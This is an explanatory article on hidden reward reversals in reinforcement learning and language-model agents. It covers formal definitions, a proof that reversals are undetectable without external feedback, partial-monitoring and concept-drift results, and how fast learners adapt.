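# Hidden reward reversal in learning agents, and how far it can be detected without external feedback

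## What is a hidden reward reversal?

A hidden reward reversal is a change in an agent's environment after which behaviour that used to be rewarded is penalised, or the best option becomes a worse one, while everything the agent sees when it chooses stays the same. The agent is a system that has learned how to act to earn reward. The reversal makes what it learned wrong, although it was correct before.

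The problem comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical scores. It also arises for language-model agents, which are programs that use a large language model to carry out tasks through websites, databases and other software, and that keep notes between sessions. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (Ren and Zhang, 2026) describes an assistant that pays a friend back for dinner. It looks up the friend's account by phone number, sends the money and stores the result. Some sessions later, the number belongs to somebody else. When the user asks for another payment, the assistant retrieves its note, skips the lookup and pays a stranger. The note had become stale experience, which is a stored experience or learned value that was correct when the agent acquired it but no longer is.

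### Agent, environment, policy and value

The environment is everything outside the agent. At each step it is in some state, which is a full description of the environment at that moment. The agent receives an observation, which may show all or part of the state, and chooses an action. The transition dynamics then determine the next state, usually by giving the probability $p(s' \mid s, a)$ of reaching state $s'$ from state $s$ by action $a$. The reward function assigns a score to what the agent did. The agent may or may not see that score, and much of what follows depends on whether it does. If the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, the setup is a Markov decision process, or MDP.

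A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses an action from what it has observed. A good policy earns a high return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here $\gamma$, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. The value of a state, or of an action in a state, is the return the agent can expect from there on. Agents estimate values from past rewards rather than receiving them from the environment. If the reward function changes suddenly, the learned values therefore still reflect the old rewards until the agent updates them with new evidence.

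The nearest thing a language-model agent has to a table of values is often a note that a certain route once led to a high score. The agent's policy is whatever the model does when that note is in its context.

### A grid with two goals

Yin and Du (2026), in *GLOVE*, use a small version of FrozenLake, a standard toy problem in which an agent crosses a frozen lake square by square while avoiding holes. The map is a six-by-six grid, with rows and columns numbered from zero. One goal is at row 3, column 5, on the right-hand edge, and the other is at row 5, column 5, in the bottom corner. One goal is worth 1.0 and the other 0.5. At some point the experimenters swap the two values without changing the map.

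Suppose the edge goal starts out worth 1.0 and the corner goal 0.5, and the agent stands at row 3, column 2, with no holes in its way. The edge goal is three moves away and the corner goal is five. With a discount factor of 0.9, heading for the edge goal has a value of 0.9² × 1.0 = 0.81, and heading for the corner goal has a value of 0.9⁴ × 0.5, or about 0.33. An agent with enough practice learns both values and goes to the edge goal.

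Overnight, the two goals swap values. Heading for the edge is now worth about 0.41 and heading for the corner about 0.66, but the agent's estimates are still 0.81 and 0.33, so it keeps going to the edge. It reaches the goal without falling into a hole and earns a positive score, but that score is half of what the edge used to give and half of what the corner gives now. A report that recorded only whether the agent reached a goal would be the same on both days.

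Swapping the rewards does not always reverse the choice. If the discount factor is below about 0.71, the edge goal is still the better target after the swap, because the shorter walk outweighs the larger reward. Whether a change of reward counts as a reversal depends on how it reorders the policies available to the agent, which cannot be determined from the scores alone.

### Sign reversals, swaps and changed dynamics

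In a full sign reversal, the reward function $R$ becomes $-R$. Every return changes sign, so the ranking of policies reverses and the best policy becomes the worst. In the grid, the edge goal would give a reward of $-1.0$ and the corner goal $-0.5$, so an agent would do better to wander forever than to reach either. Because the reversal affects every reward in the same way, an agent that knew of it and had kept a record of individual rewards and state transitions could negate the rewards and plan again without any new trials. Negating its learned values would not be enough, because they are based on following the old policy.

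Swapping the best option is a milder change and probably harder to notice. Only the order of two options changes, so most of what the agent has learned stays true. Holes are still bad, goals are still good, and the way to the corner is the same. Yin and Du build a similar case in a simulated web shop, where an agent has to buy an item in a "warm color". The right answer is yellow at first and red later, while the instruction and pages stay the same.

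The reward function can also stay the same while the transition dynamics change. For example, both goals could keep their values while the ice just before the edge goal, which looks like any other ice, now carries the agent into a hole. In the case of the misdirected dinner payment, too, success still means that the friend gets the money, but the same action now has a different result. In the grid, the agent would at least find itself in the wrong square after its move. Other environments give less evidence of the change. *Experience Rot* (2026) describes a service that, after a silent change, accepts an agent's outdated request and ignores the field it does not recognise, and the agent then reports success.

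The term "hidden change" covers changes in either the reward function or the transition dynamics that leave the agent's immediate observations unchanged. Ren and Zhang call much the same thing "silent drift", and Yin and Du call it "implicit drift". A hidden change in the dynamics is also a hidden reward reversal if it makes the best option worse than another.

### The formal definition

Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, give these distinctions a precise form. They write the probability of everything that happens in one step, with $o$ for the observation and $r$ for the reward, as a product of five factors:

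$$p(s, o, a, s', r) = p(s)\; p(o \mid s)\; p(a \mid s, o)\; p(s' \mid s, a)\; p(r \mid s, a, s')$$

From left to right, these stand for the state in which an episode starts, the mechanism that turns states into observations, the implementation of the policy (which rounding on different hardware can alter, for instance), the transition dynamics and the reward mechanism. A reward-mechanism shift occurs when

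$$p_{\text{pre}}(r \mid s, a, s') \neq p_{\text{post}}(r \mid s, a, s')$$

After the shift, the same state, action and next state yield a different reward or a different distribution of rewards. For example, a step to the right onto the edge goal always gave a reward of 1.0 before the swap and always gives 0.5 afterwards, while the other four factors are unchanged. A transition-dynamics shift has the same form, with $p(s' \mid s, a)$ in place of the reward term.

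For Wibowo and colleagues, a shift is a change in the mechanism that generates the data, whatever the data look like. If obstacles move one cell per step under a fixed rule, every observation differs from the last, but no shift has occurred. Mechanisms can also change while the frequencies of observations stay the same. In one of their examples, an agent begins 70% of its episodes on the left and the rest on the right, and a camera reports its position correctly. Later, only 30% of episodes begin on the left, and the camera gives a mirror image. The agent observes "left" 70% of the time in both periods, although two mechanisms have changed. The mirrored image can reveal the change once the agent moves. Wibowo and colleagues leave open the problem of working out from observed data which mechanism has changed.

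Their definition covers much more than reversals. In their test of a reward-mechanism shift, on a 30-by-30 grid, the reward for moving changes from −0.0001 to −0.1, for hitting an obstacle from −10 to −1, and for reaching the target from +10 to +1. This changes the sizes of the rewards but not their order, so reaching the target is still best and hitting an obstacle is still worst. A reward-mechanism shift is a hidden reward reversal only if the previously best policy is no longer best and the agent's immediate observations do not reveal the change.

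An older way to describe the same situation is as a hidden-mode MDP, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Dynamically Varying Environments* (2020) covers. The environment has several modes with the same states and actions but different transition probabilities and reward functions, and the learner cannot see the switches between them. *Reinforcement Learning in Switching Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2025) adds the rule that the probability of each next mode depends on the current one. The two-goal grid has two modes, one in which the edge gives more reward and one in which the corner does. If the mode counts as part of the state, the reward function never changes, and the agent only fails to observe one feature of the state. *Forager* (Tang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) accordingly treats changing rewards as a form of partial observability. The choice of description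 matters somewhat in practice, because an agent with memory may learn to anticipate a mode that keeps coming back, whereas a change that happens once offers no pattern to learn.

### Four situations

How much an agent can find out depends less on the size of the change than on the information it receives afterwards, so the same overnight swap can fall under any row of this table.

| Situation | What the agent receives | The first trip to the edge goal after the swap |
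|---|---|---|
| 1. The reward is shown at every step | A score after each action | The agent reads 0.5 where it used to read 1.0 |
| 2. The reward is shown sometimes, or at a price | A score on some steps, or only on request | The agent reads 0.5 only if the score display is on |
| 3. The reward is never shown, but its consequences leave traces | Observations that depend on the reward | The agent sees its user look disappointed |
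| 4. Nothing the agent can observe differs | The same observations as before, and no score | The trip looks exactly like yesterday's |

Situation 1 is the usual assumption in reinforcement learning. The agent may see every reward and still not know when the rules will change. In one task by Tang and colleagues, an agent gathers mushrooms whose values depend on their colour and the region where they grow. The values change every 250,000 steps, on a schedule the agent cannot see, and a purple mushroom in the top region goes from +4 to −14. The agent receives its latest reward as an input, so it can learn of this drop from a single mushroom.

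On situation 2, *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that see the reward only if they incur a query cost. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) uses a more general model, in which a "monitor" either passes the true reward to the agent or returns a blank. Its example is a human supervisor who leaves the room. The agent no longer sees any reward, but the task is the same, and the supervisor would still give the same scores if present. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) distinguishes these blanks from sparse rewards, where the agent does observe the zeros. It also describes a corridor with a button that turns monitoring on at a cost. The optimal policy is to ignore the button and walk to the rewarding cell, because the agent earns the reward whether it sees it or not. That is sensible while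 the task stays the same, but after a reversal the agent would keep walking to that cell because it would not see that the reward had changed.

*Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Xie, Langford and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of situation 3 in which a prosthetic arm adapts to its wearer's control signals. The learner never receives a score. After each action it receives measurements that contain some information about whether the action was right, and it has to learn how to interpret them. Xie and colleagues show that a learner can do this under certain assumptions.

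Situation 4 is the extreme case. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls a case "hopeless" when rewards are never observable, and places it at the opposite end of the scale from the ordinary MDP, where they always are. Yin and Du concede that their own method has the same limit, since the drift is "observationally indistinguishable from stationarity" if neither the interaction nor any feedback changes.

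An agent's own habits can also hide a change. Suppose the edge goal stays at 1.0 while the corner goal rises from 0.5 to 2.0. An agent that always walks to the edge reads 1.0 every day, even with the score display on. This is a dormant change, which does not affect the data as long as the agent follows its current policy. To find it, the agent would need a probe, which is an action it takes to learn whether something has changed rather than to earn reward.

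### External feedback and self-generated signals

External feedback is information about success that comes from outside the agent, such as a reward, a label, a user's response or a checked result. A self-generated signal is one the agent computes from its own history and internal state, such as its confidence in a choice, a prediction error or a written critique of its own plan.

A reward the agent receives is external feedback, even though it is one number among the agent's inputs. The environment computes it by a rule the agent cannot change, so it can contradict what the agent has learned. A reward can also mislead the agent if a fault, an error or an attack corrupts it, making it differ from the true reward.

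Authors differ on what counts as external feedback. Yin and Du present their method as working without task-specific ground truth, yet they include rewards, scores and user responses in the evidence it may use. In their two-goal grid, the agent's record of its state includes the amount it has collected. All of these are external feedback under the definitions above, so the experiment does not show an agent detecting a reversal from its own signals alone.

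An agent computes its own prediction error, but it may need outside information to do so. On the first trip after the swap, an agent that expects 1.0 and receives 0.5 computes an error of −0.5. Without that score, it can only compare predicted with actual observations, which still agree in the grid. Its confidence is still based on the mornings before the swap, when the edge goal gave a reward of 1.0. A language model that checks its plan against its notes is in the same position, since the notes still list 1.0 for the edge goal.

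## When can no agent detect the reversal?

An agent that receives no score cannot detect a reversal that changes nothing it observes, however much it knows and however long it experiments. The proof is a few lines long, and its assumptions show what extra information would help an agent detect such a reversal.

### Two worlds with the same histories

Imagine two worlds, A and B. They have the same states, observations and transition dynamics, and episodes start in the same way in both. In world A the reward function is $R$, and in world B it is $-R$. Neither world shows the agent its reward. The agent's history up to step $t$ is the list of everything it has seen and done:

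$$h_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \dots, o_t)$$

If the agent follows a policy $\pi$, the probability of a given history is

$$P^{\pi}(h_t) = \sum_{s_0,\dots,s_t} p(s_0)\,p(o_0 \mid s_0) \prod_{k=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_k \mid h_k)\,p(s_{k+1} \mid s_k, a_k)\,p(o_{k+1} \mid s_{k+1})$$

The sum runs over all the sequences of states that could lie behind the observations. The product that Wibowo and colleagues use also has a factor for the reward, which drops out here because the agent never sees it. Every remaining factor is the same in both worlds, so each history is exactly as probable in A as in B. The policy can be any rule at all, including one that tries every action in every state, so probing does not help either. (A dormant change is less severe, because some other policy would expose it.)

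It follows that the agent's beliefs never move. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(B \mid h_t)}{P(A \mid h_t)} = \frac{P(B)}{P(A)} \times \frac{P^{\pi}_B(h_t)}{P^{\pi}_A(h_t)} = \frac{P(B)}{P(A)}$$

An agent that gave a reversal a 10% chance at the start will still give it a 10% chance after a million steps.

The same result holds for agents that do not reason by Bayes' rule. Take any test that reads the history and either raises an alarm or stays silent, and let $E$ be the set of histories on which it raises one. The false-alarm rate is $P_A(E)$, and the miss rate is $1 - P_B(E)$. Their sum is

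$$P_A(E) + 1 - P_B(E) = 1 - \big[P_B(E) - P_A(E)\big] \geq 1 - d_{TV}(P_A, P_B)$$

Here $d_{TV}$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. Krishnamurthy (2017) proves in the course notes *Lecture 21* that the best test reaches this bound exactly. The proof covers randomised tests, since each is a mixture of deterministic ones. In worlds A and B the distance is 0, so the two error rates always add to 1. A test that raises an alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed will miss 95% of reversals. Self-generated signals cannot improve on this, because the agent computes them from the same history.

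Real agents have usually seen some rewards, since otherwise they could not have learned a good policy. The proof still applies to an agent that trains with rewards and loses access to them when people put it to use, a case Kazemipour and colleagues mention. Suppose the reward stays at $R$ forever in world A but switches to $-R$ in world B at some step after the agent has lost access. The agent sees the same rewards in both worlds before it loses access and none afterwards, so the rewards it saw are equally good evidence for both.

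### What the agent should do anyway

An agent that cannot detect a reversal still has to act. Suppose its policy has an expected return of $v$ under the original reward function, with $v$ above zero. After a full sign reversal the same policy is worth $-v$. If the probability of a reversal is $p$, the policy's expected value is

$$(1-p)\,v + p\,(-v) = (1-2p)\,v$$

Every policy's return is multiplied by the same factor, $1-2p$. When $p$ is below one half, the factor is positive, so the policies keep their order and the best one stays best. At exactly one half, all policies are worth zero. Above one half, the order reverses, and the best choice is the policy that was worst under the original rewards.

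In the two-goal grid, heading for the edge goal was worth 0.81 before the change. With a 10% chance of a sign reversal it is worth about 0.65, and with a 30% chance about 0.32. An agent that keeps going to the edge after a real reversal loses 0.81 on each trip. It has made no error of reasoning, though its behavior looks stubborn to somebody who knows about the reversal.

The threshold of one half applies to full sign reversals. If the two goals swap values instead, the expected value is $0.81(1-p) + 0.405p$ for heading to the edge and $0.328(1-p) + 0.656p$ for heading to the corner. These are equal when $p$ is about 0.66. Because the edge goal is closer, the agent should keep choosing it until a swap is roughly twice as likely as no swap.

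These calculations need a value for $p$, and the agent may have no basis for choosing one. Kazemipour and colleagues use a worst-case rule instead. They take all the environments that the agent cannot tell apart, set every reward it can never observe to the lowest possible value, and look for the best policy under that assumption. In their example, an agent can go up to some gold bars, right to a snake, or left to either a snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold. It can never observe the reward for going left, so it assumes the worst and takes the gold.

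The rule is sensible when only some rewards are hidden. When all of them are hidden, it gives no guidance, because every reward takes the same minimum value and, in a task that never ends, every policy is equally good. It also does little against reversals, because Kazemipour and colleagues' algorithm is pessimistic only about rewards it has never observed, and a reward observed once before the change counts as known.

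### Confidence declines with time

Suppose the agent checked its reward function at some point and found it to be $R$. Since then there has been a chance $h$ at each step that the sign flips, and a second flip undoes the first. Let $v$ now stand for the reward per step under the original function. At each step the sign stays the same with probability $1-h$ and changes with probability $h$, which multiplies its expected value by $(1-h) - h = 1-2h$. After $n$ steps the expected reward per step is therefore

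$$v\,(1-2h)^n$$

and the chance that the reward is currently reversed is $\tfrac{1}{2}\big[1-(1-2h)^n\big]$. With $h = 0.01$, the figures are as follows.

| Steps since the last check | Chance that the reward is now reversed | Expected reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | $v$ |
| 10 | 9% | $0.82v$ |
| 34 | 25% | $0.50v$ |
| 50 | 32% | $0.36v$ |
| 100 | 43% | $0.13v$ |
| 200 | 49% | $0.02v$ |

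The old policy loses half its expected value in 34 steps. Its expected rewards over an unlimited future sum to $50v$, so an agent that never checks again can expect to earn no more in total than it would in 50 steps at the old rate. But the expected reward never falls below zero, so the agent has no reason to change its policy.

If the reward can instead flip only once, the expected reward at step $n$ is $v\,[2(1-h)^n - 1]$. With $h = 0.01$, this turns negative at step 69 and falls to about $-0.27v$ by step 100. The agent should therefore drop its old policy at step 69, even though it has observed nothing unusual.

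An alarm set to go off at step 69 would also go off at that step if the reward had never changed, so it cannot distinguish the two cases and has a false-alarm rate of 100%. Elapsed time can help the agent judge how reliable an old check still is, and so when a new one might be worthwhile. That judgment depends on the value of $h$ and on whether flips can undo each other, and the agent has to learn both from a source other than its unrewarded history.

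### Rewards that no experiment can reach

Kosoy (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, reaches a similar result from learning theory. In her example, the agent cannot distinguish between two states, one with a reward of 0 and the other with a reward of 1. The agent knows the reward function but not which of two hypotheses about the dynamics is true. Under one hypothesis it should always take one action, and under the other it should always take the opposite one. Nothing irreversible can happen, so the agent can experiment forever, but it will never learn which hypothesis is true. If both are equally likely, every policy earns 0.5 per round on average, while an agent that knew the true hypothesis would earn 1.

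Kosoy shows that replacing the hidden reward with its expected value, given what the agent has seen, leaves the expected return of every policy unchanged but hides the loss. For a possible sign reversal, that expected value is $(1-2p)R$. Learning theorists usually measure an agent by its regret, which is how much less reward it gets than an agent that knew the true environment from the start. After the replacement, the better-informed agent is also scored by the expected reward. In the example, regret therefore drops from 0.5 per round to zero, although the agent has learned nothing.

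Kosoy's own remedy is to restrict which reward functions an agent can have. She imagines Alice, who lives in Dominica and gives money to the Against Malaria Foundation to save somebody's life in Africa. Alice will probably never see the result, but somebody could measure it. It would be different if Alice cared about a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose existence had no observable effects. The reward in the two-state example also depends on something with no observable effects.

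To rule such rewards out, Kosoy defines a state by the probabilities of everything the agent would observe under each possible course of action. Two states with the same probabilities are therefore the same state and must have the same reward. The reward function must also be continuous, and the reward of a random mixture of two states must be the average of their rewards, weighted by their probabilities in the mixture. She then proves that every such reward function can be matched to an experiment, which consists of a policy that is certain to end eventually and a bounded score for what the agent observed. The expected score equals the reward of the state in which the experiment began. Conversely, any such experiment defines a permissible reward function.

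An experiment can reduce the reward an agent earns. In another of Kosoy's examples, an agent that wants paperclips operates levers on a closed box, where machinery bends scrap metal. It can open a shutter to look inside, but this sets the machinery moving wildly and ruins whatever the agent has made, so it must keep the shutter closed most of the time to have paperclips. Her learning algorithm therefore alternates between long periods of ordinary work and short interludes for the experiment. She counts both the reward the agent fails to earn during each interlude and the worse position it may be in afterward.

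The performance guarantee for this algorithm assumes that the rules of the world are unknown but fixed. If the reward can reverse, the agent learns from an experiment only what the reward was at that time, so it has to repeat the experiment. Kosoy's definition also doesn't give the agent any new source of information. If a supervisor leaves the room and then changes their mind, the agent could in principle find out by going to ask. But if the agent has no way to reach the supervisor, the definition excludes the supervisor's wishes from the agent's reward, even though those wishes still determine whether the work is good.

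### One informative action

The theory of partial monitoring describes more exactly how useful a source of information is. It studies repeated games in which the learner knows the table of possible losses but sees only limited feedback instead of the loss it has just suffered. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2018), in *Cleaning up the neighborhood*, use a spam filter as an example. In each round the learner labels a message "spam" or "not spam" and loses 1 if the label is wrong. It gets the same feedback in every round. Changing the message from spam to not spam swaps the losses of the two actions, so the game is a small version of a hidden reversal. The learner's regret, measured here against the best single action in hindsight, grows in proportion to the number of rounds, and such games are called hopeless.

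They then add a third action, "don't know", which incurs a loss of $c$ and reveals whether the message was spam. If $c$ is more than one half, regret over $n$ rounds grows as $n^{2/3}$. If $c$ is between zero and one half, regret grows roughly as $\sqrt{n}$, and if $c$ is zero, regret can be zero. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, regret is 10,000 in the first case and 1,000 in the second, compared with on the order of a million in the hopeless game. *On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (2023) describes the classes similarly, calling a game hard if getting information requires a large loss, easy if the loss is small, and hopeless if no action provides information.

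The condition that separates hopeless games from the rest is that the learner can work out differences in loss from its feedback. Write $\ell_{ai}$ for the loss of action $a$ under outcome $i$, and $\Phi_{ci}$ for the feedback that action $c$ gives under that outcome. For two actions $a$ and $b$, there must be a function $w$ such that

$$\sum_{c} w(c, \Phi_{ci}) = \ell_{ai} - \ell_{bi} \quad \text{for every outcome } i$$

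Researchers call this condition global observability, and *Efficient contextual partial monitoring with general function approximation* (2026) still assumes it. In the spam game, the right-hand side is $-1$ when the message is spam and $+1$ when it is not. With only the first two actions, the feedback never varies, so the left-hand side is the same under both outcomes and the condition fails. If "don't know" is also available, the condition holds because $w$ can be $-1$ for one of that action's two signals and $+1$ for the other.

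In these results, the opponent may change the outcome in every round, but the learner is measured against the best single action over the whole game. A learner can do well by that standard and still respond slowly to a reversal that changes the best action halfway through.

The agent also has to choose the informative action, and common exploration methods may not lead it to do so. Many of them rely on optimism, where the agent assigns a high value to anything it does not yet know and therefore tries it. In *Beyond Optimism*, the agent can push a button to turn monitoring on. An optimistic agent gives a small coin and a large coin the same high value and collects the small one because it is closer. It would have to push the button first to learn that this is a mistake.

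### Changed labels on unchanged inputs

Machine-learning engineers face the same problem with systems that only make predictions. A model receives an input $x$, such as a loan application, and predicts a label $y$, such as whether the borrower will repay. The joint probability of inputs and labels has two parts:

$$P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$$

Concept drift is a change over time in this distribution. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) calls a change in $P(x)$ virtual drift and a change in $P(y \mid x)$ real drift. For example, lenders see virtual drift when they start to receive more applications from young people, and real drift when applicants of the same kind as before become less likely to repay. Reward corresponds to the label, so a hidden reward reversal is a real drift that leaves $P(x)$ unchanged. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection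 without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025) states that real drift alone cannot be detected without labels, although virtual drift or a mixture of the two can.

Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, proves a version of this for a model that ranks stocks. A second model looks at the same inputs and estimates how wrong each ranking is likely to be. It would be convenient if an investor could combine those estimates into a warning that the market had changed. Sanderink shows that the balanced accuracy of any such warning, which is the average of its success rates on changed and unchanged markets, is at most

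$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 + \delta)$$

where $\delta$ is the total variation distance between the inputs before and after the change. This is the bound from the two-world argument in another form, and for $\delta = 0$ it gives 50%, the accuracy of a coin toss. The number of stocks makes no difference.

To illustrate the bound, Sanderink also tested the method on small photographs, measuring the probability that the detector gives a changed batch a higher score than an unchanged one (0.5 is chance). This probability was 0.955 when the pictures themselves were corrupted and exactly 0.500 when only the labels changed. On real stock data, where the bound is less strict because the inputs also shift somewhat, it was only about 0.55.

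Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, ran a comparable test on 1.37 million loans from an 11-year period. Four monitors tracked the input features and the model's scores, prediction entropy and confidence. They responded when Solozobov altered the features, but all four changed by exactly zero in every time window when Solozobov altered only the relation between features and repayment. This result was inevitable because none of the monitors uses the labels and nothing else was different. The experiment confirms the logic, but it does not measure how often lenders encounter a change in that relation alone.

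The obvious remedy is to wait for the labels, but according to Solozobov these take 30 to 180 days for a suspected fraud and one to three years for a consumer loan. Sanderink's results imply that a monitor needs outcomes of some kind to have guaranteed power against pure real drift, though Sanderink adds that having them does not make it reliable. In the stock data, a monitor that used early, partial outcomes raised the alarm a median of 25 trading days sooner than one that used a slow average of completed outcomes. But acting on outcomes lowered the return per unit of risk, from 2.73 to 1.88 in a simulation on past data. The rule tested there stopped trading when recent rankings had done badly or other warning signs appeared. It kept the investor out of the market 47.2% of the time and reduced the largest loss in a crisis only from 7.4% to 6.7%.

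### When the reward leaves a trace

The two-world argument assumes that observations are exactly the same before and after the change, but in practice they may differ slightly. In *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data*, Souza, dos Reis and colleagues (2020) see no reason to believe an earlier claim that $P(x)$ and $P(y \mid x)$ seldom change together. For instance, a change that shifts all the data in one direction can alter both. Since the bound on the two error rates is $1 - d_{TV}$, even a small difference in the observations makes some detection possible.

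Detecting the reversal may take a lot of data, though. Suppose a user frowns after 20% of correct payments and 30% of wrong ones, and that each reaction is independent of the others. For one payment, the total variation distance is 0.1, so the error rates still add up to at least 0.9. Krishnamurthy gives an inequality showing that the distance after $n$ observations is at most $\sqrt{nK/2}$, where $K$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how much two distributions differ. Here $K$ is about 0.026. The agent therefore needs at least 63 payments to bring the sum of the error rates down to 0.1, and probably many more, because the inequality is loose. Unless the agent checks in some other way, it may send all of those payments to a stranger.

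To detect the reversal, the agent must also know what a frown means, and that meaning must stay the same. If the user frowns at 20% of payments both in a world where the payments are right and in one where they are wrong, the two worlds again produce identical histories. Assuming a link between reward and observation restores detection only by excluding the second world, and the agent cannot verify that assumption from the frowns.

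A similar assumption lets an agent apply what it has learned about rewards in one place to another. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* calls a problem solvable if at least one policy is optimal under every reward function that the agent cannot rule out. In its experiments, a simulated robot waters eight plants on a ten-by-ten grid. It gets a reward of 1 for watering a dry plant and −1 for watering a wet one. In one version, it can see these rewards if it accepts a penalty of 0.2 per step. The robot trains a neural network on the rewards it has seen and uses the network's predictions where it sees none. Agents using this method performed almost optimally even in some environments that are unsolvable by the paper's definition.

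The method works when unmonitored plants follow the same rule as monitored ones. If the owner reversed the rule for all plants, a few monitored waterings could reveal it everywhere. If the owner reversed it only for the unmonitored plants, the network would keep applying the old rule to them. The experiments include similar errors, in which the network extends rewards to states where they do not hold. The proposed protection is to train several reward models and choose a policy that does well on average under the worst few of them, which makes the robot more cautious where it cannot see its reward.

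Even when the data contain a trace of the reversal, a particular monitor may discard it. Hallberg Szabadváry (2026), in *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales*, studies tests that give each new example a single score for how well it fits the earlier ones, then watch for changes in those scores. These tests cannot detect a change that leaves the distribution of scores the same. Hallberg Szabadváry demonstrated this by replacing images of handwritten digits with handwritten letters, selected so that their scores matched. The test did not detect the change, although a person could have seen it at a glance.

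### When the agent knows what kind of change to expect

An agent that knows its reward can only be $R$ or $-R$ needs less feedback to detect a reversal, but it still needs some. If rewards are free of noise, one nonzero reward shows which function is in force, and if the reward has been reversed, the agent can negate its other records. An agent that must allow for any change would need to revisit every state and action whose reward might matter. Inferring the reversal from one reward works only if that reward is genuine, and a no-free-lunch theorem for corrupted rewards shows that an agent cannot assume this.

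An agent may also know that real changes come together with visible ones. If an online shop redesigns its pages whenever it changes its rules, an agent can use the new design as a warning. But most visible changes may be harmless. Solozobov cites a study of deployed supply-chain models in which every statistical test for a shift in the data gave a highly significant result, but none of the shifts mattered in practice. Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, points out that detectors that use only inputs can report only virtual drift. They miss every change that affects only the relation between inputs and labels. Detectors that monitor the model's errors treat every alarm as real drift, even when only the inputs have changed.

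### When change is slow

An agent that sees no reward cannot track even a gradual change in the reward function. Each intermediate reward function produces the same histories as the one before it, so the two-world argument applies to every stage of the change.

Slow change does help an agent that can check its rewards now and then, because it limits how quickly an old check goes out of date. Suppose the agent in the two-goal grid has just confirmed that the edge goal is worth 1.0 and the corner goal 0.5, and it knows that neither reward can move by more than 0.001 per step. Heading for the edge is better by about 0.48. In the worst case, the edge reward falls while the corner reward rises, and that lead shrinks by about 0.0015 per step. The edge goal is therefore sure to remain the better choice for 328 steps, during which the agent doesn't need another check. This guarantee holds only if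 the assumed speed limit is correct, and an overnight swap of the two rewards would break it at once.

Noise makes slow change harder to follow. Souza and colleagues note that when one rule turns into another through many intermediate stages, neighbouring stages may be impossible to tell apart. If each reading of the edge goal's reward has a random error of about 0.1, averaging 100 readings reduces the error to about 0.01, but the reward may change by 0.1 while the agent collects them.

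## How quickly does an agent respond to a reversal when it sees the rewards?

An agent that sees its rewards can detect a reversal without any special method, because the rewards stop matching what it expects. It rarely changes its behaviour at once, and the delay depends mainly on how much weight it gives to rewards from before the reversal.

### Step sizes and averages

Many reinforcement learners keep an estimate $Q$ of what an action is worth and correct it after each reward $r$:

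$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha\,(r - Q)$$

The difference $r - Q$ is the prediction error, and the step size $\alpha$ is the fraction of that error the agent corrects each time. Suppose an action has always given a reward of +1, so that $Q$ is 1, and the reward then changes to −1. After $n$ penalties the estimate is

$$Q_n = -1 + 2(1-\alpha)^n$$

With a step size of 0.1, the action's estimated value is 0.06 after six penalties and −0.04 after seven. If the agent could also do nothing for a reward of zero, it would stop after seven penalties.

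Other agents use the plain average of all the rewards an action has given. This works well as long as nothing changes, but each new reward changes the average less as the record grows. After 1,000 rewards of +1, 100 penalties of −1 lower the average only to 0.82, and it takes 1,001 to bring it below zero. The delay is about as long as the agent's earlier experience with the action, so agents with more experience take longer to respond.

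A larger step size shortens the delay but makes the estimate less reliable. If the noise in the rewards is independent, an estimate with a constant step size $\alpha$ eventually has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\alpha/(2-\alpha)}$ times that of the noise in a single reward.

| Method | Penalties until the estimate is negative | Random error before the change, relative to one reward |
|---|---|---|
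| Step size 0.5 | 2 | 58% |
| Step size 0.1 | 7 | 23% |
| Step size 0.01 | 69 | 7% |
| Average of 1,000 rewards | 1,001 | 3% |

These figures apply to an action with an immediate reward. When the reward is several moves away, the agent corrects its estimate for the last move first and its estimates for earlier moves later. For example, an agent in the two-goal grid might keep walking the same three-move route to the edge goal after a full sign reversal, updating its estimate for each move from its estimate for the next one. With a step size of 0.1, its estimate for the last move would turn negative after 7 trips, the one before it after 17, and the first after 27.

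If the two goals swap values, the agent may never change course. Its estimate for the edge falls from 0.81 to 0.41, which is still higher than its outdated estimate of 0.33 for the corner. It will not correct the corner estimate unless it visits the corner.

De la Rosa, Dusparic and Cardozo (2026), in *Adapting the Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Changing Action Spaces*, measured how long an agent took to adapt on a nine-by-nine grid. The agent started in the centre, and a goal worth +100 moved between opposite corners every 300 episodes. The ordinary learner used a step size of 0.1 and explored less as training went on. After the goal first moved, it took an average of 256 episodes to settle on a good route again. After the second and third moves, it did not do so within the 300 episodes available.

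Their own method, MORPHIN, keeps a running total of how far each episode's reward departs from the average so far, and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. The agent then goes back to exploring at the maximum rate. It also uses a larger step size whenever its prediction errors are large. It needed 136, 175 and 168 episodes after the three moves, and took 23,292 steps over the whole run, compared with 40,684 for the ordinary learner. Because MORPHIN changes both exploration and step size, the comparison does not separate their effects. In a traffic simulation by the same team, the alarm missed a change from heavy to light traffic because the new rewards lay within the range of earlier ones.

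### Old experience in a replay buffer

Some agents store their experience and keep learning from it. The best-known example is the deep Q-network (DQN), which uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action. It stores every transition (a state, an action, the reward and the next state) in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from the buffer. When the buffer is full, each new transition replaces the oldest one.

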